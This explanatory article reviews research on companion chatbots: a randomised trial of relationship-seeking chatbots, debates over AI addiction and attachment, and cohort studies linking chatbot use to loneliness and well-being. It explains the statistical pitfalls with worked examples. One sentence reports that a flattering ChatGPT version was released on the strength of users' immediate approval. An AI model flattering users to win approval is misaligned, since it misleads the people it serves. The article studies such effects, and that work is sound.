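On scales from 0 to 100, averaged over the month, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but not more helpful. People also became more attached to the relationship-seeking chatbots. Separation distress, which the researchers measured with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", was 6.0 points higher, and feeling understood by the AI was 10.3 points higher.

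These averages combine a moderate dose with a strong one, and people responded to the two differently. An exposure-response curve shows this difference by plotting the outcome at each level of exposure. The curve can be a straight line, stay flat up to a threshold, rise steeply and then level off, or rise and then fall. Kirk and colleagues found that appeal and attachment both rose and then fell, peaking at about λ = 0.5 and dropping by λ = 1.

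To allow for such shapes, the researchers fitted curves of the form

outcome = a + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³.

If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, this is a straight line. For engagingness, likeability and separation distress, b₁ was positive and b₂ and b₃ were negative, so the curve rises through the middle of the range and falls at the top end.

Fitting a straight line to the same data would lead to bad advice. The scores below are invented but have roughly the shape that Kirk and colleagues found.

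| Dose (λ) | Attachment score | Score on the best-fitting straight line |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 40 | 41.4 |
| −0.5 | 42 | 43.1 |
| 0 | 47 | 44.8 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 46.5 |
| 1 | 44 | 48.2 |

The line rises by 1.7 points per step, so its highest point is at the strongest dose. A developer who relied on it would expect toning a chatbot down from 1 to 0.5 to lower attachment by 1.7 points, but attachment would rise by 7 points. If the hump were perfectly symmetrical, such as 40, 45, 50, 45 and 40, the best-fitting line would be flat, and a researcher who fitted only a line would report that the dose had no effect.

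Comparing two groups can mislead in the same way. At the end of the month, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot, which took a little time. They did so most often at moderate relationship-seeking, but the rate was also raised at the coldest dose. When the doses within each group were averaged, the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people with the coldest chatbot were curious about how it would respond. About 16% of them felt worse after the farewell, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other doses.

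Five doses show that the curve turns, but not exactly where. The peak was also measured on only one model, which is now old. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the strongest dose put people off because it exceeded what they expect from a machine, as a nearly human robot can. That is plausible, and the coherence ratings make garbled replies an unlikely explanation. But a more capable model might express the same warmth less clumsily, and people might then keep responding to it beyond the point where Llama put them off.

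The researchers also had GPT-4.1 score how strongly 100 other models, released from 2023 to 2025, sought a relationship in their replies to 100 test prompts. Scores rose by about one point per year of release on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 scored about the same as the steered Llama at λ = 0.28. If the curve applies to those models, making one somewhat warmer would move it towards the peak. This is only a rough guide, because two models with the same score on single replies can still differ in many other ways that affect their users.

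### Fading appeal and growing distress

People found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking chatbots and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, so slightly more than half of the change came from people getting used to a chatbot they had initially found dull.

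This is another reason not to judge a chatbot by early ratings. A company that tested these models for one day would overestimate how much more engaging people would find the warm ones a month later. In April 2025, OpenAI relied partly on users' immediate approval when it released the flattering version of ChatGPT.

Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and it rose faster at higher doses, by 0.61 points a week for each unit of λ. Over the three weeks between the first and last weekly survey, that adds up to a difference of about 2.7 points between the average relationship-seeking dose (0.75) and the average relationship-avoiding one (−0.75). The evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.045). Most of the overall rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

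People felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on, and this decline was faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Their growing attachment would be less worrying if the relationship were also improving in other ways, since couples often become more attached as the initial excitement fades.

People who had used a relationship-seeking chatbot for four weeks were also more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100. In the single-session study, the dose made no difference to this a month later. The contrast suggests that repetition matters. The 5.8-point difference is itself good evidence of an effect, because the researchers randomised the dose within each study. Participants were also more likely to say goodbye after four weeks than after one session (44% compared with 28%), but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one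 or the other.

Most people noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but its memory made little difference to how much they liked it or to most of the other outcomes.

### No gain in emotional or social health

Kirk and colleagues also checked whether the month of conversations left people happier or less lonely, which could still have made it worthwhile. Before and after the month, they measured depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and contact with others, then combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

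Compared with the relationship-avoiding chatbots, the relationship-seeking ones changed emotional health by −0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and social health by 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13), where positive numbers mean better health. These intervals are narrow enough to make a large average benefit or harm over four weeks unlikely. Participants had at most about three and a half hours of conversation over the whole month, so the results don't apply to people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours a day.

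People did feel slightly better immediately after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. This benefit shrank over the month too.

The topic had a small effect on emotional health. People assigned to discuss personal matters ended up 0.09 standard deviations worse than those assigned to discuss politics. This could mean that the personal conversations did harm or that the political ones did some good. Kirk and colleagues prefer the second reading, because people who discussed politics for a month ended up better off than those who had only one session, while people who discussed personal matters did not. But this argument relies on a comparison between the two studies, so it isn't based on random assignment as the 0.09 difference is.

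### Wanting more while liking less

Kirk and colleagues interpret these trends using a distinction from addiction research. *Liking* is the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and *wanting* is the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a long-term smoker may crave every cigarette and enjoy few of them. On this view, wanting a chatbot more while liking it less is a sign of dependence.

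The group averages can't show whether this happened to anyone. If liking fell in one half of the participants and wanting rose in the other half, the averages would look the same as if both had happened in the same people. The researchers therefore estimated a trend for each participant. They used separation distress to measure wanting, and the ratings of likeability and engagingness to measure liking. An earlier version of the paper gives these proportions:

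| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 44.8% (aligned engagement) | 23.4% (signs of dependency) |
| Wanting did not rise | 12.7% (healthy satiation) | 19.1% (aligned disengagement) |

Nearly a quarter of participants showed signs of dependency, meaning that their wanting rose while their liking fell, but this is a weak result on its own. Wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 42.5%, so if the two were unrelated, 29% (0.682 × 0.425) would show both by coincidence. The observed figure is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together, as they do with most things people enjoy.

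Individual trends are also noisy because each participant reported separation distress only four times. Suppose someone's distress truly rises by 1.9 points a week, but each answer varies by about 10 points (one standard deviation) for unrelated reasons. A line fitted to four such answers has a standard error of about 4.5 points a week and will slope downwards about a third of the time. Statistical methods that draw on the whole group's data reduce these errors but don't remove them, so some people in each of the four profiles are there by chance.

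Comparing the profiles between randomly assigned groups is more informative, because noise of this kind affects both groups.

### One more person in 23

Kirk and colleagues report this comparison as a number needed to harm, the number of people who must be exposed for one more person to show the harmful outcome. It is the inverse of the difference in risk:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure).

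For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot rather than a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person showed the profile, so the risk was 4.3 percentage points higher (1/23 = 0.043). With the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this fits a rise from about 21% in the relationship-avoiding group to about 25% in the relationship-seeking group. A 21% risk is odds of 0.21/0.79, or 0.266. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.340, which is a probability of 0.340/1.340, or 25.4%.

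So out of every 23 people with a relationship-seeking chatbot, about six would show the profile, and about five of those six would have shown it with a relationship-avoiding chatbot too. A number needed to harm is easier to grasp than an odds ratio, but it depends on how common the outcome is without the exposure. If that baseline were only 2%, the same odds ratio of 1.28 would give a number needed to harm of about 183. The figure of 23 therefore doesn't apply to rarer outcomes, such as a clinical disorder.

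The researchers used a one-sided test, meaning they tested only whether relationship-seeking raises the risk, not whether it lowers it. This halves the p-value when the result is in the expected direction, so a result can pass the usual threshold on weaker evidence. With about 800 people in each group, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly 0.2 to 8.4 percentage points, so the number needed to harm could be anywhere from 12 to about 500. The earlier version of the paper reported a number needed to harm of 20 instead of 23. It also reported 12 for people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot, compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

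A more basic problem is that the profile can be more common with the warm chatbot even if that chatbot doesn't make anyone want it more than the cold one would. Suppose wanting rises in 70% of people with either chatbot, regardless of whether their liking falls. Suppose liking falls in 30% of people with the cold chatbot and 36% of people with the warm one, because the warm one was more exciting at first and its novelty wears off. The profile will then appear in 21% of people with the cold chatbot and 25.2% of people with the warm one, which is almost exactly the reported difference.

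Something like this probably explains part of the result, since liking fell with the relationship-seeking chatbots and rose with the relationship-avoiding ones. It can't explain everything in the trial, because separation distress was higher on average with the relationship-seeking chatbots and grew somewhat faster. Those two findings are better evidence of attachment than the profile is. Even in the last session, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, so many of those who "liked it less" may have gone from liking it a lot to liking it moderately.

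The profile describes only the direction of two trends over four weeks, so it is not a diagnosis either. Someone whose distress rises from 5 to 10 out of 100 while their ratings fall slightly would fit it.

### Whether dependence on AI is addiction

Some psychologists think that researchers use words such as "attachment" and "addiction" too freely. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The team examined 12 studies of people's relationships with robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies do not establish true attachment or behavioural addiction.

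The review's standard for attachment comes from research on human bonds. An attached person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them for comfort when distressed, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and is distressed by separation. Problematic use has separate criteria, such as losing control over the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm.

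By these standards, Kirk and colleagues have evidence for part of attachment and almost none for addiction. They measured separation distress with one question, and one of their reliance questions asked about wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, which is close to turning to it for comfort. But participants talked to the chatbot on a fixed schedule, so nobody could lose control of how much they used it. Kirk and colleagues are cautious about the comparison with addiction, noting that a larger dose typically intensifies dependence in addictions, whereas their strongest dose put people off. They think the likelier harm is that heavy use displaces healthier activities.

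The review covers work from 2010 to 2025. The team does not claim it is exhaustive, and the records of their original search no longer exist. The 12 studies also involve physical robots and older scripted chatbots. They do not establish addiction, which is a reason to be cautious about using the word but only weak evidence that no one is addicted.

Other researchers are convinced that some people are addicted to chatbots. A University of British Columbia team analysed 334 posts and comments from online forums. According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, the forum users described symptoms that match criteria for behavioural addiction, such as a chatbot dominating their thoughts and failed attempts to quit. In UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the study's senior author, Dongwook Yoon, calls AI addiction a growing problem and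 complains that some researchers deny it is real. The university acknowledges that it is not yet a clinical diagnosis. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) also argue that intensive chatbot use can fit within a framework of behavioural addiction, but their paper is a viewpoint article, not a new study of users.

A similar dispute concerns attachment. Harvard's D3 research institute presents Julian De Freitas's argument that companion chatbots are "hyper attachment objects". They respond personally and immediately, with little risk of rejection. In one study, Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. But a rating of closeness doesn't show that someone uses the chatbot as a secure base, and people who choose Replika were probably already looking for closeness.

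The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because forum posts can show that some people say they have lost control, while the review is about whether research has established a disorder. Both can be right if a small number of users are in serious trouble and most people who are fond of a chatbot are not. The posts can't show how many users are in trouble, because the researchers chose only posts about addiction.

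### What a valid measure would need

Existing questionnaires can't settle the dispute, partly because they measure different things. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* finds that researchers either adapt scales from social media, smartphone or internet addiction or write their own. Some of the new scales may not distinguish emotional dependence from practical dependence, and others measure strong attachment but not dependence. Definitions also vary. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* lists several, including an excessive attachment that is difficult to stop and a feeling of "incompleteness" without access to AI.

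Even deciding which questions belong to which scale is a matter of judgement. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) measures problematic use with a scale adapted from one for ChatGPT. The paper omits questions about anxiety without access and failed attempts to cut down, because both overlapped with a separate scale for dependence. That avoids counting the same symptom twice, but the omitted questions are among those a clinician would most want to ask. A low score on the shortened scale therefore can't rule out problematic use as many readers will understand the term.

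A valid measure would have to separate emotional from practical reliance and then look for loss of control. The LLM-D12, a dependency questionnaire, has questions on both kinds of reliance. But *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) explains that the questionnaire does not diagnose addiction, because it does not require relapse or loss of control. Measuring the amount of use doesn't solve this problem. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment or a central role in how someone manages their emotions.

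Researchers could get better evidence of control from behaviour by asking people in advance how long they intend to use a chatbot each day, recording how long they actually use it, and checking whether those who try to cut down succeed. Spending an hour as planned may be a reasonable choice, but repeatedly spending three hours after planning twenty minutes probably isn't, even if both users give the same answers about how much they like the chatbot.

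The measure would also need evidence of impairment, such as missed work or lost sleep, preferably confirmed by records or by someone who knows the person. Sadness at the end of a month of daily conversations isn't impairment, since people can also be sad when an evening class ends. Researchers would have to show that the questionnaire can distinguish this sadness from a worsening life by following people with high and low scores and checking whether the high scorers later have more trouble at work or with their friends. Kirk and colleagues' profile has not been tested this way, so it is not known whether the additional person in 23 would be any worse off a year later.

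## Following users for a year: does loneliness come first?

The trials described so far lasted about a month at most. Longer studies are usually cohort studies, in which researchers can see whether people become lonelier after using chatbots more or use chatbots more after becoming lonelier (reverse causation).

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) report a 12-month study of this kind. According to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 adults answered at least one of four surveys, spaced four months apart. Half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia. Of these adults, 979 answered all four surveys and another 466 answered three.

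In each survey, participants reported how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as asking for advice on life decisions, having regular social conversations or seeking companionship. They also rated how emotionally isolated from other people they had felt over that period. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use each time. The definition is broad, so someone who asks ChatGPT whether to accept a job may count along with someone who has an AI girlfriend.

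### Predicting each from the other

A cross-lagged model uses two equations to study which change comes first. One predicts loneliness now from earlier loneliness and earlier chatbot use, and the other predicts use now from earlier use and earlier loneliness:

loneliness now = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier use + error

use now = c × earlier use + d × earlier loneliness + error

The numbers a and c measure how much people stay the same from January to May. People who are lonely in January tend to be lonely in May too, whatever they do in between, so the model has to account for this before we can use it to draw conclusions about chatbots. If b is positive, then among people who were equally lonely in January, those who used chatbots more were lonelier in May. If d is positive, then among people who used chatbots equally in January, the lonelier ones used them more in May. Pure reverse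 causation would make d positive and b zero.

When Folk and Dunn used the question about emotional isolation, they found a relation between loneliness and chatbot use in both directions. Folk called both effects small and similar in size in an interview for 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. He thought they suggested a feedback loop but cautioned against the word "spiral", because something else in people's lives could be increasing both loneliness and chatbot use.

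A real feedback loop doesn't have to become a spiral. Suppose a and c are 0.6 and b and d are 0.05, with both measures in standard deviations. Someone who is one standard deviation above their usual level on both measures after a bad winter will be 0.65 above it after four months, 0.42 after eight and 0.27 after a year. Without the loop, the last figure would be 0.22, so the loop slows the recovery but doesn't prevent it. The person would get steadily worse only if a and b added up to more than 1.

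A small coefficient can still matter if the exposure continues. If the same person kept their use one standard deviation higher permanently, the model would add 0.05 standard deviations to their loneliness every four months, and 60% of the earlier increase would persist each time. Ignoring the feedback from loneliness to use, their loneliness would level off 0.125 standard deviations higher, which is two and a half times the effect over a single interval.

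### Lonely people and lonely months

The simple version of the model has a serious flaw. Some people are lonelier than others for most of their lives, and some use chatbots more than others year after year. If these lasting differences are related, the model can show effects that don't exist.

Suppose 60% of the variation in each measure comes from lasting differences between people and 40% from random ups and downs. People who are generally lonelier also generally use chatbots more, with a correlation of 0.5, but the ups and downs in one measure are unrelated to those in the other. The two equations then give about 0.13 for both b and d, even though changes in loneliness never lead to changes in chatbot use, or the reverse. This happens because one answer in January is an imperfect guide to how lonely somebody generally is. Their chatbot use adds information about that, so it helps to predict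 their loneliness in May.

Folk described two small coefficients of similar size, so the result depends on separating lasting differences between people from changes within each person. Researchers can do this with a random-intercept model, which estimates an average for each person and then analyses only the departures from it. They can then test whether someone who used chatbots more than usual *for them* was lonelier than usual four months later. *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains that this removes all stable differences between people, including unmeasured ones, provided the influence of those differences is constant.

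*Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* notes that the two kinds of comparison can even give opposite answers. People who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't, but each of them is probably in less pain after taking one. Similarly, chatbot users could be lonelier than other people, yet less lonely in the months when they use chatbots most. Folk and Dunn write that "increased social chatbot use predicted increased loneliness". Comparing lonely people with less lonely people can't support that claim, because it is about changes.

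A random-intercept model needs at least three surveys, and it doesn't remove confounders that change over time, as *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* points out. Folk and Dunn asked about one obvious example, breakups, and about other major events, such as moving house or becoming a parent. People tended to feel less socially connected after a breakup but did not use chatbots more, and major events in general did not predict more chatbot use. This makes a breakup a less likely explanation for their result, but slower changes, such as a depression that develops over several months, are still possible explanations and call for other statistical methods.

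### One question or a broader scale

Folk and Dunn found a relation in only one direction when they used a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected used chatbots more four months later, but greater chatbot use was not followed by a significant drop in connection.

| | Loneliness predicts later use | Use predicts later loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| One question on emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
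| Broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant relation |

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is part of a person's stable self-image, which a few months with a chatbot is unlikely to change. Feelings of isolation change more easily, so an effect would show up there first. This is plausible, but it also means the social connection measure was not a very sensitive test, because if hardly anyone's score changes in four months, there is little change for chatbot use to predict.

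Measurement error could also produce the split. A single question is usually noisier than a scale with several, because there are no other answers to average out an odd reading of it. As in the MIT and OpenAI trial, adjusting for a noisy earlier score removes only part of the earlier difference, and the rest looks like an effect of chatbot use.

For example, suppose chatbots have no effect on loneliness, true loneliness correlates at 0.8 from one survey to the next, and lonelier people use chatbots somewhat more (a correlation of 0.3). If 40% of the variation in answers to a single question is noise, the simple model will show use having a false effect of about 0.08 on loneliness. With a scale that is only 10% noise, the false effect will be about 0.02. A study of 2,000 people could easily detect an effect of 0.08 and miss one of 0.02. A random-intercept model doesn't solve this problem,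 because most of the noise ends up in the departures from each person's average.

To show that chatbots affect isolation and connection differently, a researcher also has to compare the two estimates directly. The result for isolation was statistically significant and the result for connection was not, but the estimates may be close together, on either side of the threshold.

The evidence is stronger that loneliness leads to chatbot use, since that relation appeared with both measures. That finding also agrees with Nagata and colleagues' review of research on teenagers. This study gives weaker evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, though the randomised French trial of daily personal conversations with AI independently supports that effect.

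### Missing people and a four-month gap

Of the 2,149 participants, 979 (46%) answered every survey and 704 answered only one or two. Someone who answered only once provides no information about the order of events. The others who left early may have differed in important ways from those who stayed. Folk and Dunn would have missed some of the worst outcomes if people stopped answering after becoming very isolated, and some of the best if people stopped because they had made friends and become busy.

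The gap between surveys also limits which effects researchers can find. If a week of heavy chatbot use makes someone lonely for a month, most of the effect will be gone four months later. Participants also described each four-month period as a whole, so the survey can't show what came first within it. Someone who reports both heavy use and isolation from January to April may have become isolated in February and turned to a chatbot in March, or the other way round. Researchers also shouldn't convert an estimate for four months into one for a day or a decade.

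Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions. In an exploratory analysis, researchers have not committed in advance to one set of measures and adjustments, so they may find a pattern that would disappear under another reasonable choice. Chance alone does not explain the overall result well, because three of the four relations in the table were significant. But the relation that matters most for chatbot safety is the one that changed with the choice of measure. A new study could settle this by naming one measure of loneliness in advance.

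### One survey of Character.AI users

Folk and Dunn studied adults in general, most of whom did not use chatbots socially. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, focused on people who did. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, and 237 of them also donated chats totaling 464,687 messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

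Well-being was the average of six 1-to-7 ratings of life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who chose companionship scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than other users with the same intensity of use (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70).

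More intensive use, on the other hand, went with higher well-being, by 0.27 points per unit. But the intensity scale combines time spent with other questions, including whether users are proud to tell people about their chatbots. Contented people may be prouder of what they do, so the result doesn't mean that spending more time with chatbots is good for people.

The gap between companionship users and others was larger among intensive users. The estimated gap was about 0.71 points for people one unit above average intensity and 0.09 for people one unit below. This pattern appeared when the researchers classified people by their stated main reason for use, but not when they used people's own descriptions of the relationship.

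All these figures come from a single survey, so they can't show whether low well-being or companionship came first. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to choose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, as one would expect if loneliness drives people to them. Zhang and colleagues say that reverse causation and confounding are possible.

Public accounts of the study were less careful. Stanford (2026) said it found that users with limited social networks felt lonelier "after seeking emotional support from chatbots". Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, says in PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The researchers had no measurements of users' loneliness from before those users started using Character.AI, so they could not observe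 such a change.

### The same platform a year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users between September 2024 and September 2025, and 439 of them again about a year later. This study and the group's earlier one used the same recruitment rules and their dates overlap, so many of the same people are probably in both. The studies shouldn't count as independent evidence.

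By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This may be because relationships with chatbots deepen over time, but people who never formed one may also have been more likely to stop using them.

The researchers then predicted well-being at the second survey from well-being at the first and chatbot use at both. Each additional standard deviation of intensity at the second survey was associated with well-being that was 0.08 standard deviations lower (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14). Intensity at the first survey was not significantly associated with later well-being once the model included intensity at the second. Results for self-disclosure and companionship were similar in size, though several were close to the threshold for significance or missed it.

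The main association is between two answers that people gave in the same survey. Adjusting for well-being a year earlier removes many earlier differences between users. But if someone became depressed in the eleventh month and then began talking to a chatbot every night, chatbot use would still be associated with the fall in well-being in the model.

Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by simulating use between the surveys as a weighted average of the two reports plus random noise. The association remained negative but weakened as they gave the first report more weight. This can't establish the order of events, because an average of two reports adds no information about what happened between them. One would expect the weakening if current unhappiness and current use are related for reasons other than an effect of earlier use.

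The researchers could have checked for reverse causation by testing whether low well-being at the first survey predicted more chatbot use at the second. They had both measurements, but their main models leave out this relation. With only two surveys, they also could not use a random-intercept model to remove lasting differences between people.

Drop-out is a larger problem here than in Folk and Dunn's study, since 63% of participants did not return. About 60% of the original sample were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, and roughly 92% of those still active answered again. Still, drop-out was not random, since participants with higher well-being and more intensive chatbot use were less likely to return.

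Losing such people can create a false association. Suppose half of 200 heavy users and half of 200 light users are unhappy, so use and unhappiness are unrelated. If only 25% of the happy heavy users return for the second survey, but 50% of everyone else does, that survey will include 50 unhappy and 25 happy heavy users. Two thirds of heavy users will then appear to be unhappy, compared with half of light users.

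Zhang and colleagues used a standard correction for drop-out, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adds a term based on it to the models. They acknowledge that it can't remove bias from causes they didn't measure. Drop-out also makes simple averages misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 at the first survey and 4.41 at the second, but the first average includes the 743 people who never returned, so the difference doesn't measure how much anyone's satisfaction fell.

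### Does the harm run through human contact?

*Living with AI Companions* is more specific about displacement, claiming that the links between chatbot use and lower well-being were "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction". In epidemiological terms, in-person interaction would be a mediator.

The researchers estimated this path in two steps. They first estimated how much less time heavier users spent with other people in person, and then how much lower well-being was among people who spent less time with others. Multiplying the two gives the part of the association that runs through human contact. For intensity, this is

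−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

| Measure of chatbot use | Use and time in person | Time in person and well-being | Through human contact | Remaining association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship, from descriptions | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

On every measure, the part of the association that runs through human contact is a little under a third of the total, so these numbers do not support the word "mainly". The researchers emphasise that the remaining part was not statistically significant. But for intensity, its confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.01, so the data fit a substantial remaining association better than none. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the remaining association for intensity was −0.11 and statistically significant.

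The path through human contact is also very small. It links one standard deviation more chatbot use to well-being about 0.03 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7.

A more basic difficulty is that the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, along with chatbot use and well-being. They could not check whether contact had fallen since the first survey, let alone whether it fell after chatbot use rose. Someone might lose a job, see fewer people as a result, feel worse and fill the empty hours with Character.AI. The question about contact explicitly included co-workers, so this person would report less contact, more chatbot use and lower well-being. If enough participants were like this, the model would produce much the same numbers even if chatbots displaced no human contact.

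The first step is also weak because the researchers did not adjust for well-being at the first survey when they related chatbot use to time with others. Unhappy people may both withdraw from others and turn to chatbots. The well-being score also partly overlaps with the supposed mediator, time with others. Three of the score's six questions are about loneliness, belonging and support from other people, so some relation between the two measures is almost guaranteed.

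This study doesn't establish displacement, though it may well happen. A better test would measure chatbot use, human contact and well-being at three or more times, and check whether use rises before contact falls, and whether contact falls before well-being does. Researchers can also randomly assign changes in AI use and measure contact before the final outcome, as in the two-week experiment in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Even then, contact itself isn't randomly assigned, so something else could still explain a link between contact and loneliness.

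## A proposed cohort study of teenagers and depression

The year-long surveys couldn't rule out that something else, such as a slowly developing depression, caused both the chatbot use and the loneliness. Parikh and colleagues sketch a study that would use epidemiologists' methods for dealing with this problem. Researchers would enrol people aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis of depression, record their chatbot use for 12 months and count new depressive episodes. An episode would mean a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a depression questionnaire for adolescents scored from 0 to 27. The researchers would adjust for mental health at the start, socioeconomic status, social media use and relationships with peers.

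The sketch is one paragraph long, so it leaves most of the hard decisions to whoever runs the study.

### The trial it would imitate

Parikh and colleagues recommend several methods, including target trial emulation, in which researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would run if they could, then follow each part as closely as possible using data on people who made their own choices. The method suits this question because no ethics committee would let anyone assign 14-year-olds to a year of nightly conversations with a companion chatbot.

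A protocol might look like this. The limits of 30 and 5 minutes are only examples, since the sketch gives none.

| | Ideal trial | Imitation with a cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Ages 13 to 17, no earlier diagnosis, PHQ-A below 11 | The same |
| Patterns of use | At least 30 minutes of personal conversation with chatbots a day for 12 months, or under 5 minutes | The same, as teenagers happen to follow them |
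| Who follows which pattern | Chance decides | Teenagers decide, and researchers adjust for their reasons |
| Start of follow-up | Day of assignment | First day on which an eligible teenager begins a pattern |
| Outcome | PHQ-A of 11 or more in any monthly questionnaire | The same |
| Estimate | Difference in 12-month risk if everyone kept to one pattern or the other | The same |

The protocol adds a PHQ-A score limit at entry because a teenager can be depressed without a diagnosis. It also drops diagnoses from the outcome measure. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research agenda, notes that chatbot use may delay young people in seeking professional help. If it does, heavy users will receive fewer diagnoses than equally depressed light users and will look healthier than they are. Giving everyone the same questionnaire on the same dates avoids this. The questionnaire has to be repeated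 often because the PHQ-A covers only the past two weeks, so infrequent questionnaires could miss someone who was depressed in spring and well by winter.

Researchers would do better to enrol teenagers before they start using chatbots, or when their use changes, than to enrol established users. Suppose heavy use triggers depression in 10% of the teenagers who take it up, always within three months. A study that enrols teenagers who have been heavy users for a year and aren't depressed will find no effect, because it excluded everyone the chatbot harmed. Many participants would already be established users, since 64% of American teenagers told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use chatbots.

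Researchers can also make the opposite mistake by waiting until December and sorting people by their average use over the year. A teenager who became depressed in March and turned to a chatbot in April would count as a heavy user who became depressed, although the depression came first. Researchers should count only chatbot use from before the episode.

### Measuring use

Parikh and colleagues divide a person's exposure to the technology into access, tools used, intensity of use, purpose of use, and dependency, or how much the person relies on it.

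The study's result could depend heavily on what teenagers use AI for. *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England* (Yap, Orben and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,443 pupils aged 12 to 15. While 25.5% used generative AI daily for any purpose, only 5.0% used it daily for social reasons, so about four in five daily users were not daily social users. If daily social use raised the risk of depression by five percentage points and other use had no effect, comparing all daily users with everyone else would show a rise of only about one point.

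Dependency works less well as an exposure. A trial could assign somebody 30 minutes of AI use a day but couldn't assign them a feeling of dependence, which may be a step between use and depression. Dependency also overlaps with depression, the outcome. Nagata and colleagues reproduce an 11-item dependency scale that asks about restlessness and irritability when generative AI is unavailable, and a depressed teenager may be restless and irritable anyway. It makes more sense to measure dependency separately, as a possible mediator.

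Researchers can measure how intensely teenagers use AI from device logs or by asking them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from 6,488 people aged 4 to 17 whose parents had installed a monitoring app. About half of those aged 15 to 17 had used a generative AI app between September 2024 and April 2025. Users of all ages averaged 2.37 minutes a day, but the median was about 11 seconds, and the heaviest user averaged nearly three hours.

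This lopsided distribution would make the study expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in depression from 10% to 13%, researchers would need about 1,770 teenagers with each pattern of use. If 2% of teenagers were heavy users, a random sample would need nearly 90,000 of them, so researchers would probably have to recruit heavy users directly.

The logged times are low partly because the monitoring app mainly recorded typing. Someone who types one line and spends five minutes reading the reply, or who talks to the chatbot aloud, may use it for much longer than the app records. The study found that about a third of participants had used a generative AI app at all, and its data came from devices, not self-reports. Nagata and colleagues mistakenly cite it as showing that about a third of young people report daily use.

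Logs can also be inaccurate or incomplete. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, a keystroke study of 3,363 young users, includes eight apparent one-year-olds, probably because parents mistyped a birth date or a family shared the device. Logs from a teenager's own phone miss anything they do on a school computer or a friend's phone.

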